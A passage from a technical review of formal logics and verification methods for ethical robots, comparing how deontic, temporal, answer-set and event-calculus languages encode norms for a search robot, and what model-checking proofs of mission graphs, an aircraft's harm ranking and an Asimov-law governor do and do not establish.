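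The drawback is that the robot can no longer automatically infer plain "report" from "given entry, report" and "I have entered". Someone has to add a rule about which facts count as the condition, normally everything that is now settled. José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a logic for this in 1997, Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen reported in 2017 that some of its conditions conflict, and Carmo and Jones revised it in 2022. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) continued work on the problem.

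**The defeasible repair.** A defeasible logic draws a conclusion by default and withdraws it when a fact gets in the way. In *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), any obligation that a rule produces has to be consistent with the known facts. Once the entry is a fact, the rule against entering no longer yields a duty, so the chain that led to "ought not to report" never starts. Answer set programming can do something similar. Following Gupta and colleagues' treatment of the dog, the robot's norms become:

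```
enter :- not -enter, not enter.
:- -enter, not -report.
:- enter, not report.
enter.
```

Take away the last line, leave the solver free to choose whether the robot enters and reports, and it finds two acceptable worlds: no entry and no report, or entry and report. Put the line back and only the second remains. Two things about this solution deserve a buyer's attention. The no-false-alarm norm and the reporting norm now have the same form, because Gupta and colleagues translate O(p → q) and p → O(q) into the same constraint, so the distinction that caused the paradox has largely gone. The constraints also only reject worlds and never produce a statement such as "the robot has a duty to report". An investigator who wants a record of the broken ban needs one more line, such as `breach :- enter.`

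In the deontic cognitive event calculus, obligations are already dyadic, with a separate place for the condition. The reporting norm is roughly O(robot, t, inside, happens(action(robot, report), t+1)). Temporal logic produces no paradox, because □¬inside and □(inside → ◇report), where ◇ means "eventually", are consistent. But any run in which the robot enters violates the specification, whether it then reports or hides, so the team has to check the reporting norm separately, without the ban. The mission graph needs an arrow from each goal to "leave the zone" and on to "report", which is simple to draw. Description logic may also be able to handle the norm, since *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) treats Chisholm's sentences in a special logic for legal vocabularies.

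### Harm as a means

The fifth norm forbids using a harm as the means to a good, so the language must be able to express cause. Standard deontic logic can't, and the mission graph represents only the order of goals. Temporal logic can express before and after, but this is too weak. Night follows the cutting of a net in every possible run, but the cutting doesn't cause it. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier therefore added a symbol for one fact bringing about another in all possible futures, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*. In description logic, a team can define a forbidden act as one that causes a harm that causes a good. The reasoner will classify acts correctly as long as somebody has listed every cause by hand.

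A program written in the event calculus can derive causes from a description of the world. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) first describes the world without ethics, specifying what holds at the start, what each event requires, and what it changes. A trolley moves along the track one section at a time, and if it reaches a section with people on it, a crash follows automatically. Other rules trace which events follow from the agent's action. An ethical layer then identifies chains in which an act leads to a good through a harm. In earlier programs, the programmer marked a death as intentional or not, so every new story needed a new program.

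In the trapped diver case, the good outcome is that the diver doesn't drown, so the good lies in an event not happening. The 2015 rules cover this case because they count harms prevented as well as goods caused. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, use a shorter rule that checks only for a good event further down the causal chain, so a team using it would have to enter "diver freed" as an event.

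The 2017 framework can express much else, including five theories that judge by consequences and three based on duties. The test case for them all is a doctor choosing among three experimental treatments. Out of 100 patients, alpha cures 15 and kills 20, beta cures 30 and kills 25, and gamma cures 50 and kills 30, though 30 of those cures depend on organs from the dead. When good means helping, the program for act utilitarianism permits only gamma, with a net score of 20 against 5 for beta and −5 for alpha. When good means respecting the right to life, every survivor counts as good, the scores become 60 for alpha, 50 for beta and 40 for gamma, and only alpha is permissible. The theory and the treatments are the same in both runs, so the change in verdict comes entirely from the definition of "good".

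In the 2015 model the agent acts once, at time zero, and the 2017 paper leaves plans with several actions to future work, so neither covers a robot at sea that must leave a zone and then report. Berreby and colleagues represent intention only indirectly, by treating anything used as a means as intended.

The Rensselaer group represents intention directly. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote several versions of the doctrine in their calculus. *Strength Factors* (2017) explains that the doctrine's conditions need both operators for mental attitudes and a calculus of events. The group can also add the doctrine as a layer on top of an existing system, even a neural network, as long as that system exposes a few of its parameters.

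### A limit on probability

None of the six languages in its basic form calculates the chance of an accident. The usual workaround is to store an estimate as a fact, but this is easy to get wrong. For the norm "act only if the probability is below one in a thousand", with risk in parts per million, the ban `:- occurs(A,T), risk(A,R), R >= 1000.` wrongly allows every action without an estimate. A safer version defines `low_risk(A)` from the estimate and forbids any action for which `low_risk(A)` cannot be derived.

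Probabilistic temporal logic can state the norm properly, as P<0.001[◇harm]. A program can then calculate the probability of harm from a model of the robot and its surroundings. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used one such program, PRISM, on a simulated robot that tries to keep two people out of a hole, and calculated a 0.71875 probability that the second person falls in. *Strength Factors* adds a system for uncertainty to the Rensselaer calculi, but a team would still have to connect that system to a probability such as one in a thousand.

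The table collects the results for the basic languages.

| Norm | Mission graph | Description logic | Temporal logic | Standard deontic logic | Answer sets with event calculus | Deontic cognitive event calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping lane | Name only | For a written plan | All but the numbers | All but the numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Permission | Yes | Misses absent steps | Yes | No order in time | Yes | Yes |
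| Rescue above zone | As an exception | As an exception | As an exception | As an exception | Yes | As an exception |
| After a breach | As arrows | For a written plan | As a separate check | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm as a means | No | If causes are listed | Order only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probability limit | Name only | Stored estimate | With an extension | Name only | Stored estimate | With an extension |

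### Why expressive power costs reasoning power

In this table, the two event-calculus languages are clearly the most expressive. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman gave a general reason to expect that greater expressiveness makes reasoning harder. They argued that much of a language's expressive power comes from what it lets people leave unsaid. A simple database has to record a specific fact, such as that the diver is at the north buoy. In logic, somebody can write that the diver is at the north buoy or the south buoy, that some diver is missing, or that the diver is not on the boat. A program can look up an answer in the database, but with the logical statements it has to reason through the cases, which double with each "or" just as they do with each yes-or-no condition in a mission.

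They backed this up with a small description language. The time needed to compare two definitions in it grew only as a polynomial (such as the square) of their length. Adding one seemingly simple construct, which narrows a relation as in "a child who is a doctor", made the problem intractable, meaning that the time grows exponentially in the worst case.

Later work has ranked the main languages by computational complexity. A program can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but the known general methods for finding one take exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems need only modest memory but are probably harder still.

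| Language | Question | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Mission graph without loops | Can the mission reach this goal? | In step with the size of the graph |
| Propositional logic | Can these statements all be true? | NP-complete |
| Answer sets, no variables | Is there a solution? | NP-complete, harder with "or" in conclusions |
| Answer sets, with variables | Is there a solution? | Exponential time, even with lucky guesses |
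| Basic modal and temporal logic | Can these statements all be true? | PSPACE-complete |
| OWL 2 description logic | Is the vocabulary consistent? | Doubly exponential time, even with lucky guesses |
| First-order logic | Does this follow from nothing but logic? | Undecidable |

With doubly exponential growth, raising n from 5 to 6 takes 2^(2ⁿ) from about 4 billion to about 18 billion billion. The OWL 2 standard therefore includes three smaller versions in which the main questions can be answered in polynomial time. All three leave out number ranges, so the "at least 1,000 m" in the shipping-lane norm again has to be expressed outside the language.

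The deontic cognitive event calculus contains first-order logic and inherits its undecidability. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) say that it needs new methods of automatic proof, and they sketch an algorithm for a fragment. The event calculus in answer set programming is easier to automate. According to *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus* (2014), a solver can handle the full calculus if the domain is given and finite. A search area divided into cells and time steps meets this condition.

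These are worst cases. Ordinary problems are often much easier, and programs solve large NP-complete problems every day. Still, a rich language brings a risk of slow reasoning that a mission graph without loops doesn't, so a team that chooses a rich language should measure how long reasoning takes with its own norms.

### The complexity of ethical theories

The philosopher Jakob Stenseke asked the same question about ethics itself. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, starts with a salad bar where the taste of a mixture doesn't depend simply on the taste of its ingredients. The only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. For 50 ingredients, at a billion salads a second, that takes 13 days, and for 60 it takes about 37 years. (The paper prints 37 billion years, which seems to be a slip.)

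A machine that tries to produce the best total consequences has the same trouble with plans of action, and it also has to infer causes from uncertain evidence in a world it can only partly observe. Duties seem to need less computation, because "do not lie" removes options instead of comparing them. But a machine that follows only rules that would be best if everyone followed them has to work out what everyone else will do. Finding a stable arrangement, in which nobody gains by disobeying a signal such as a traffic light, takes polynomial time, but finding the best one is NP-hard in nearly every class of game with a compact description. Stenseke treats virtue ethics as learning good character from experience, which makes it subject to the computational complexity of learning.

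Logics for duties differ a good deal in how hard they are to compute with. Consistency is undecidable for one fragment of "seeing to it that" logic, which deals with what agents bring about. By contrast, Guido Governatori and colleagues have a tractable defeasible deontic logic. It is tractable because it allows only simple statements and their negations, with obligation and permission attached to them, so the shipping-lane norm's "or" would need rewriting.

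Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That follows if "perfect" means always finding the best answer to any problem a theory can pose, a standard no human meets either. The conclusion has little bearing on a search robot with 40 norms and a few dozen possible actions. Stenseke also stresses that an intractable logic can be very useful in practice, and suggests that it may be easier to design settings in which good rules are simple to follow than to compute good rules in any setting. The rules of the road at sea already do this for ships that meet. In the doctoral thesis *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) argues for building moral machines up from the human practices they will join.

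### The limits of a small language

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield instead designed a very small language for a consequence engine, a component that simulates each action open to a robot and compares the results. A program in this language consists mainly of a severity for each outcome, such as 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole, and a list of actors in order of priority, with humans before the robot. The engine adds up the severities for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. If several remain, it repeats the step for the robot.

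Suppose the robot can either pass uncomfortably close to a person or keep its distance and fall into the hole. With invented numbers, passing close has severity 1 for the human and 0 for the robot, while falling has severity 0 for the human and 10 for the robot. Most people would want it to squeeze past. But the engine compares the outcomes for humans first, which rules out passing close and leaves only the hole before it compares the outcomes for the robot. Raising the robot's 10 to a million changes nothing. Dennis and colleagues point out that the language cannot rank a very bad outcome for the robot above a mild one for a person. A single weighted sum could. The robot that inspired the language used weighted sums, but its designers chose the weights so that danger to a human still came first.

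The paper lists other gaps. An outcome is equally bad in every context, which doesn't work for a home robot that has to balance privacy against reporting an emergency. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can choose an action that leaves it with only bad next steps. It also depends on its simulator, and somebody else has to set the priorities. For the search robot, the language could rank a rescue above protecting the reserve if the team scored damage to the reserve as harm to a lower-ranked actor. It couldn't express that entering without permission is worse than entering with it, unless the simulator reported them as different outcomes.

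### How the test misleads

A "yes" in the table means that a norm fits, but encoding it can still take a lot of work. Gupta and colleagues encode a friend's duty to return a borrowed car by noon, with the battery at the same level unless it needs replacing. The norm takes four lines of deontic rules. The working program takes nearly 40 lines, including comments, because it also has to handle a wrecked car, a sick borrower and a borrower with no money, and to state that someone who never returns the car hasn't returned it by noon. Programs can also grow when they run, since many answer set solvers replace each variable with its possible values before they start solving. If a planner has to consider 5,000 distances, 200 depths and every second of an hour, the one-line shipping-lane ban can become 3.6 billion rules. The team should record the number of lines for each norm, the time the solver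 takes, and how many lines change when somebody adds an exception.

A framework can also appear to express a norm when the encoding leaves key words undefined. Any language with names in it can state "do not perform bad acts" without defining "bad". Bonnemains and colleagues define precisely how a duty-based judgement follows once an act is classed as good, neutral or bad, but they leave open how a machine would classify acts, which they admit is complex and depends on context. So the team should list every term that its encoding uses without defining, along with the sensor, calculation or person that will supply its value. This is a small task for "distance", but for "harm" it may be most of the difficulty of the project.

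The test also gives credit for features that an application doesn't need. As an invented example, the robot's 40 norms might include 24 limits, 8 permissions, 5 exceptions and 3 duties that apply after a breach. The deontic cognitive event calculus can express what the officer believes about the robot's intentions, but none of these norms requires that, and the calculus is still undecidable. The same feature could decide the choice of framework for a care robot whose norms forbid leaving a patient with a false belief about a medicine.

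## Testing provability: what is proved, about what, and at what cost

When a supplier calls a robot "formally verified", a buyer also needs to know which property was proved, for which model of the robot, and under which assumptions. Suppose a supplier has proved that the search robot never enters the marine reserve, which is a property of the robot's position. The model might be a chart divided into squares, with a list of the moves the robot can make. The assumptions might include a position error of at most 50 m and a current slower than the robot's top speed. If a strong tide makes the current faster than that, it can carry the robot into the reserve even though the proof is correct.

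Logicians write M ⊨ φ to say that the property φ holds in every run of the model M. The assumptions have no separate symbol because engineers usually build them into M, so they are easy to overlook.

### Three levels of control

The naval group's vehicles use the Rational Behavior Model, a 1993 design based on how a crew runs a submarine. The execution level, like the junior sailors, moves the rudder and controls the engine from moment to moment. The tactical level, like the officers on watch, combines small actions into behaviours, such as searching an area or avoiding an obstacle, and maintains the vehicle's model of its surroundings. The strategic level, like the commanding officer, chooses which goal to pursue next.

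The strategic level doesn't use a map or a clock. It starts a goal, then waits for one of three results from the tactical level: the goal succeeded, it failed, or continuing would break a constraint. The mission graph then determines the next goal. The group wants proofs about this top level, where the number of goals and results is finite, and relies on testing and past experience for the two levels below.

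### Counting the runs of a mission

The group's standard example is a mission with five goals. In its simplest form, each goal has two outcomes.

| Goal | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet another vehicle in area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

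We can count the complete runs by working backwards. From goal 5 there are 2 ways for the mission to end. Both outcomes of goal 4 lead to goal 5, so there are 2 + 2 = 4 ways from goal 4, and likewise 4 + 4 = 8 from goal 3. Goal 2 leads to goal 3 or goal 5, which gives 8 + 2 = 10. Goal 1 leads to goal 2 or goal 3, which gives 10 + 8 = 18. The mission has 18 complete runs but only 10 transitions, two for each goal.

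A person can rehearse 18 runs. In the method that Brutzman and colleagues described in 2013, a program announces each goal and the tester types whether it succeeded. This tests the logic that will run at sea, because the strategic level receives the same answers whether they come from a person, a simulation or the vehicle.

However, rehearsing every run soon becomes impossible. A mission with twenty goals in a chain, each with three outcomes that all lead to the next goal, has 3²⁰ runs, or about 3.5 billion. At ten seconds each, rehearsing them would take about 1,100 years. But the graph has only 60 transitions, so a program can check it as in the count above, by visiting each goal once and recording what can happen from there.

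Some properties depend on earlier events, such as whether an officer has given permission. The program then has to track a yes or no alongside each goal, which at most doubles the work to 120 transitions. Ten such facts could multiply the original 60 transitions by 1,024, to only about 61,000. The group requires missions at this level to be small enough for a human operator to test exhaustively. This rule is sensible for keeping missions readable, but automatic checking could handle far larger ones.

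For the five-goal mission, a checker would confirm that every run ends and includes an attempt to reach the recovery position. It would also confirm that the mission can end as "complete" after both searches and the rendezvous have failed, because the label depends only on whether the vehicle gets home. One published test log from 2013 ends with "Mission succeeded" although the vehicle never obtained its sample. To interpret a proof about mission success, a reader needs to know how the graph defines "success".

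The group added the third outcome later. In 2013 it treated a looming breach of a constraint as an ordinary failure, but suggested separating the two. In the later version, if the vehicle searches area A and finds nothing, it goes on to search area B, but if a constraint stops the search, it goes straight to the rendezvous. Requiring the designer to specify both responses is useful because the two outcomes often call for different ones. The group's open-water trials with two vehicles, Phoenix and Aries, did not include the third outcome.

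### Why the group gave up rule-based missions

Phoenix, the earlier of the two vehicles, used a mission written as rules and facts in Prolog instead of a mission graph. Prolog searched for a proof that the mission could be carried out under those rules, and the vehicle's actions were side effects of the search. If Prolog found no proof, the vehicle aborted.

Every Phoenix mission in the water succeeded, but the group abandoned the method because it gave them no list of paths to test. They objected to working out actions by inference, not to Prolog, which they later used to write mission graphs. The program that steps through a graph takes 14 lines of Prolog, and the orders for the example mission take 28.

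They supported the decision by saying that Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that integer arithmetic cannot have any axiomatic basis. This is a mistake. Arithmetic has had axioms since the nineteenth century. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, and that a program can list, is incomplete, meaning that it neither proves nor refutes some statement about whole numbers. By contrast, Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of addition alone has a complete set of axioms and a procedure that settles every question, and Alfred Tarski did the same for elementary geometry. The rules for a mission with five goals and three areas don't need the arithmetic that Gödel's theorem is about.

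The group also argued that systems based on predicate logic, which can make statements about "all" and "some" objects, are generally undecidable and so should not control a mission at the top level. But when no procedure works for every set of rules, someone may still be able to settle the question for a particular set.

The group's own work contains a counterexample. They broke "search area A" down into a procedure for exploring an area divided into cells. The vehicle moves into an unexplored neighbouring cell if there is one, and otherwise goes back a cell and marks the one it left as an obstacle. Because the procedure has loops and may need any amount of memory, the group classed it as a Turing machine, a model of computation whose correctness nobody can prove in general. They also pointed out that the procedure always finishes if the area is finite. With N cells, the vehicle can move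 forward into a new cell at most N − 1 times, and each step back undoes one forward move, so it makes at most 2(N − 1) moves, or 798 for 400 cells.

Questions about a rule-based mission with a fixed list of goals, places and vehicles are usually decidable too, because a program can write out every case, though this may be slow. The group's ontology is also written in a part of predicate logic designed to be small enough to be decidable.

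Their decision may still have been right for a more practical reason. The designer can see where each failure leads in a mission graph, whereas in a rule-based mission someone has to run the inference to find out. Changing one rule can also alter behaviour in a part of the mission that nobody was checking.

### What the ontology checks and what it takes on trust

A well-formed mission graph can still assign a vehicle a task it can't do. The group's Mission Execution Ontology is meant to prevent this by describing missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, including each vehicle's features. If a vehicle has a sonar that can test the constraint on distance from ships, a reasoner concludes that the vehicle can identify breaches of that constraint. A vehicle should be able to perform a mission only if it can accomplish every goal and identify a breach of every constraint.

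The group could not write all their rules in OWL, the standard language for such ontologies. One rule they could not fully express was that no goal may come after itself, which bans loops. OWL can state that no goal is its own immediate successor, but this misses a loop in which goal A leads to goal B and B leads back to A. Catching longer loops would require stating that the relation "comes somewhere after" never links a goal to itself. OWL 2 does not allow this for a transitive relation (if C comes after B and B comes after A, then C comes after A), because its designers restricted such combinations to keep reasoning decidable. The group instead checked for loops with ordinary software running beside the reasoner.

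The requirement that a vehicle can identify *every* constraint caused a more serious problem. The group wanted to say that if a vehicle can identify all of a mission's constraints and accomplish all its goals, it can perform the mission. They found this hard to express, but could easily express the reverse, that if a vehicle can perform the mission, it can identify all the constraints.

The reversed rule is true but makes a poor check. Suppose someone records that the search robot can perform a mission with a constraint about surface ships, although it has no sensor to detect them. Unless the ontology also states that the robot can't identify that constraint, the reasoner will infer that it can, just as it inferred that a missing permission step must exist somewhere.

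In 2022, Brutzman and colleagues wrote that the ontology can validate that a mission has no run in which the vehicles fail to comply with constraints. But the model contains only names for goals, constraints and capabilities, not the conditions that signal a breach. The main assumption is that every recorded capability is real. The reasoner can establish only that the plan is consistent with the records, which is useful before a launch but much weaker than proving compliance at sea.

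The group eventually allowed loops as long as each had a time-out. Loops had been an obstacle to rehearsal, because a mission that can repeat a step has no fixed list of runs. They had never been a serious obstacle to automatic checking of a finite graph, because a checker can stop when it returns to a goal it has already examined. A time-out guarantees that the mission ends, provided that the clock works and the level below obeys it. But a proof that the mission ends would still hold if the robot ran out of time beside a diver in trouble, so the team should also check where the time-out arrow leads.

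### Ranked harms in an uncrewed aircraft

Model checking of agent programs covers more of the decision. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues wrote a program for an uncrewed aircraft that normally follows the rules of the air. If its ordinary plans run out or don't work, it gets new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the program uses a ranking to choose the least bad plan.

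In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe place to land. Higher numbers are worse.

| Landing site | Concerns violated |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low flying (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low flying (2) |
| Empty public road | Infrastructure (4), low flying (2) |

The program compares the worst violations first, which rules out the field with people. The worst violations of the other two options tie at 4. The power lines add a violation at 3 and the road does not, so the aircraft lands on the road.

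The researchers used a model checker on another scenario, in which an aircraft on a collision course keeps matching the program's evasive turns. The checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any point, so it covered every order in which the program might try its plans. For each of the four concerns, the researchers proved that whenever the program chose a plan that violated that concern, every untried plan violated something at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds, and the model had 54 states.

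They concluded that the agent will always make the most ethical choices. In a later article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) make the more careful claim that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". *Formal Raising* (2026) adds that the choice is the most ethical according to a specified policy. Both qualifications matter because the researchers in the first study wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario, so the proof assumes that the planner has found the sensible options and labelled their dangers correctly. If the planner overlooks an empty field, the program will land on the road and the proved property will still hold.

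The study also assumes that the aircraft is in exactly one known situation at a time, such as taxiing or landing, and that each situation has one ranking of concerns. The researchers point out that overlapping situations could leave two concerns with no order between them. *Formal Raising* reports that Ghosh and Smith used model checking in a more recent study of an uncrewed aircraft and allowed for changes in the surroundings.

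The ranking itself can be wrong, as an example in the 2013 paper shows. In a scenario where the brakes fail on the runway, the text ranks hitting a crewed aircraft as the worst outcome, at 4, and damage to the uncrewed aircraft as the least bad, at 1. The printed program swaps these numbers. A program using the printed numbers would continue straight into the crewed aircraft. This is probably a slip in the listing, because the researchers report that the agent turned left, away from both the aircraft and a member of staff on the right.

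A proof that the program follows its ranking would succeed with either set of numbers. To catch the error, someone has to state a property about outcomes, such as "the aircraft never heads for a crewed aircraft if it can turn left". Dennis and Fisher describe checks of this kind for the landing scenario, covering every combination of available sites. A buyer can easily find out whether a supplier has such checks by asking it to swap two ranks and run its checks again. If nothing fails, the checks cover only whether the program follows its ranking.

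### A governor that applies Asimov's laws

The aircraft was hypothetical, and its developers wrote the program in a special-purpose language. Checking a real robot raises the question of how closely the model matches the robot. Dennis and colleagues had faced this question in their work on the consequence engine.

The original experiment used small wheeled robots, two of which played people heading for a hole. The ethical robot rescued at least one person in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. To model-check the system, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt it in Java on a five-by-five grid. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that a person does not fall in if the robot believes the person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them.

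In the grid model, the first person never falls in and the second does with probability 0.71875, so the robot always saves at least one person and saves both about 28% of the time. The laboratory results differ partly because of noise and starting positions, and partly because the robot in the model always makes the same first move. Neither the proof nor the experiment was faulty, but the proof was about the grid model and not the laboratory setup.

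In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wrote the ethical part of a real robot's software as a separate Python module and built a tool that automatically translates it for a model checker. Two small humanoid robots shared a 3 m by 2.5 m arena with one "dangerous" object and one safe one. One robot played a human. The other had an ethical governor, which predicted the result of each possible task about once a second and picked the best.

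The governor used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics: protect humans, obey orders, protect yourself. The researchers chose them as a familiar example, not as a serious code of ethics. The module compares two tasks by how far each leaves the human from danger, then by how well each carries out an order, then by how safe each keeps the robot. If the tasks are still tied, it picks the one with a longer wait at the meeting point when the human is far from danger, or the one with a shorter walk when the human is close to it.

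The checker fed the module every possible result of the comparisons, without running the simulation or measuring any distances. On each of the first three scores, a task can be better than another, worse or equivalent, and on the tie-break it is better or worse, so one pair of tasks has 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. Three tasks make three pairs, which gives 54³ = 157,464 combinations. The module has two tie-breaks, which doubles both figures, and it passes through several states for each combination.

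The three laws became three properties that must hold whenever the robot chooses task 1 over task 2. First, task 2 must not be better for the human. Second, if task 2 would have carried out the order better, task 1 must be better for the human. Third, if task 2 would have been safer for the robot, task 1 must be better for the human or carry out the order better. The published formula for the first property swaps the two tasks, which makes it false of the module. The checker presumably worked on a correct version, but a buyer should ask for the file given to the checker rather than rely on the formula in a report.

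| Check | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and intruder | 54 | 21–25 seconds |
| Governor, two tasks | 1,192 | 43–52 seconds |
| Governor, three tasks, any comparison results | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| Governor, three tasks, consistent comparison results | 1,708,076 | 64–76 hours |

The researchers got the three-task check to finish by adding assumptions. Without them, the checker considered impossible cases, such as task 1 being better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No task is best in that case, so the module chooses nothing, and the checker quickly found a counterexample to the claim that the robot always ends up with a task. The researchers then required the comparisons to be consistent, so that if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, task 1 also beats task 3. With this restriction, they proved in about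 three days that the robot always chooses a task.

The assumption is reasonable, because the results can't form a cycle if each task gets one score per criterion and the module uses the same scores in every comparison. The assumption would fail if the software ran a new noisy simulation for each pair. Bremner and colleagues discuss a method for such cases, in which engineers write the assumptions down once and generate both the checker's model of the world and a runtime monitor from them. The monitor can then react if real conditions fall outside those the proof covered.

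The proof also covers fewer tasks than the governor compared in the experiments. Bremner and colleagues argue that three tasks are enough, because the governor generates three new ones when it predicts that the human will get too close to danger. But it adds these to the tasks already on the list, so in the rescue experiments it compared five: the two objects and three points where it could intercept the human.

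A short argument on paper covers any number of tasks. The module chooses a task only if it beats every other task. If a task is worse for the human than another, it can't beat that other task on this criterion, or on a later one, because the module reaches later criteria only when the earlier ones are tied. So the module never chooses it. The same reasoning covers the other two laws. This argument concerns the definition, whereas the checker worked on a translation of the actual code and could have found a programming mistake. A careful team would use both, starting with the argument because it takes a few minutes rather than three days.

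### What the cost depends on

Going from two tasks to three multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, even though the three-task figure is for the restricted version. The time grew even faster, because the checker handled about 28 states a second with two tasks and about 7 with three. Bremner and colleagues explain that their tool is designed to check real Java programs, which is slow, and that they used it on a translation of a Python program. Their checks were therefore slow without providing the method's main benefit, a guarantee about the code that actually runs. A checker built for Python might be much faster, so the hours in the table are a poor guide to what is possible.

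Nallur reports that verifying four properties of the aircraft in the 2016 study took four days, compared with less than two minutes for four properties in the earlier study. He doubts that a model checker could keep up with an aircraft whose surroundings and policies change during a flight. The checker's speed matters less if the team checks the policies beforehand, but then each new policy needs another run. A three-day check is tolerable if a norm changes every month, but not if a commander needs to change one an hour before launch. In that case, a mission graph that a computer can check in under a second has a real advantage.

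*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers it unrealistic to formally verify a whole robot, including its cameras, motors and learned components, and expects formal methods to supply only part of the evidence. Bremner and colleagues likewise verify a separate ethical module and test the rest. This approach works only if the module has final control over the robot's actions, so a buyer should also ask what prevents other software from moving the robot without going through the module.

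### What no proof here covers

Both the naval missions and the governor rely on other components to detect problems. In the naval missions, the strategic level changes course when the tactical level reports an imminent breach, and the proof begins with that report. If the report never comes, the mission continues on a path the checker has approved.

Some constraints are hard for any vehicle to test. One in the naval example requires the vehicle to be able to detect ships within 5,000 m. A vehicle can check that its sonar is switched on and working, but it can't tell a missed ship from empty sea. Other constraints need a margin. Suppose, for illustration, that the search robot's position estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled since its last fix. After 20 km it could be 200 m out. To stay 1,000 m from a shipping lane, it would have to turn away when its estimated distance from the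 lane was 1,200 m, and earlier still to allow for the time it takes to turn.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose, again for illustration, that the robot recognises a looming breach 95% of the time and meets twenty in a season. The chance that it recognises all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, assuming independent errors. A team could therefore verify its mission graph completely and still expect at least one unrecognised breach in most seasons. It can find the real rate only by testing the sensors in conditions like those of deployment, and it should report that rate next to the proof.

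The proof for the governor does not cover even the comparison of distances, because the checker supplies the results. If a programmer typed "less than" instead of "greater than", the robot would steer people towards danger, and all three laws would still pass. The published definition of this comparison does have the two cases swapped, and read literally it ranks the task that leaves the human closer to danger as the better one. The robots behaved correctly in the laboratory, so the running code must have been right. An ordinary test with two known distances would expose this kind of mistake in seconds.

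Finally, a proof doesn't establish that the norms are the right ones, which was the problem with the smart home. In one of the governor experiments, the robot walked up to the dangerous object because the robot playing the human had told it to. This was correct, since Asimov's laws put obedience above self-protection, and the checker confirmed that the module always respects that ranking. But the laws don't specify whose orders count. Every property in the table would still hold if a passer-by in a public building sent an expensive robot down the stairs.

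## Testing intelligibility: whether people can read the rules and spot mistakes

A proof that a robot follows its rules won't show that the rules are wrong to let passers-by give it orders. To spot that mistake, somebody has to read the rule, work out what it allows and realise that nobody wants that. Advocates of formal rules often call them intelligible because each symbol has a fixed meaning that translates into plain English. The translation helps people read a rule, but working out what it allows and recognising that this is unwanted are harder.

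### Three abilities and the people who need them

In temporal logic, one of the search robot's norms is □(inside → ◇report). People can read it if they can say that whenever the robot is inside the marine reserve, it reports then or later. They can use it to make predictions if, told that the robot enters at noon and cannot surface until four, they answer that a report at four would satisfy the rule, and so would one next week. They can spot a mistake if they notice that the formula sets no deadline, although the coastguard wanted a report within ten minutes.

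A reader can predict a rule's output by working through one case, but to notice a mistake they must also know what the responsible people want and search many cases for one where the rule produces something else.

The officer who approves a search has to predict what the robot will do in the situations the officer will answer for, and notice a bad rule before signing, but may never need to read logic. Developers have to read the rules, predict the robot's behaviour and spot mistakes in the formal language itself, because the machine runs that version and not the English summary. An accident investigator has to read the rules as they stood on the day, trace each action in the robot's log to the rule that produced it, and decide whether the rule, a sensor or a person was at fault. Already knowing that something went wrong makes the fault easier to find. A framework may suit one of these people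 and fail another, so an evaluator should test each group separately.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

The smart home that refused to evacuate at night shows how a fault can survive when every line of the rules is readable. Dennis and Fisher published a simplified version of its model. Four causal rules describe the house, where := means that the left side is true exactly when the right side is:

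```
lights_on          := turn_lights_on
people_can_see     := lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
people_are_safe    := people_leave_house or not danger_in_house
```

The utilities are the scores already given, −1 for the lamps being on and +10 for people being safe. The model also includes the home's intentions. When the home attempts an evacuation, it intends people to leave, and when it switches on the lamps, it intends them to be on.

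The program counts one fact as the cause of another if both are true and the second would have been false without the first. To find out, it switches the first fact off, leaves everything else alone and recalculates. An action then has to meet five conditions, where u stands for utility:

1. **Acceptable act:** the action itself is not bad, so u(action) ≥ 0.
2. **No bad intention:** no intended consequence is bad, so u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c.
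3. **Some good intention:** at least one intended consequence is good, so u(c) > 0 for some intended c.
4. **No bad means:** nothing bad causes anything good, so if x causes y and u(x) < 0, then u(y) is not above 0.
5. **Good balance:** the utilities of everything that happens add up to more than 0.

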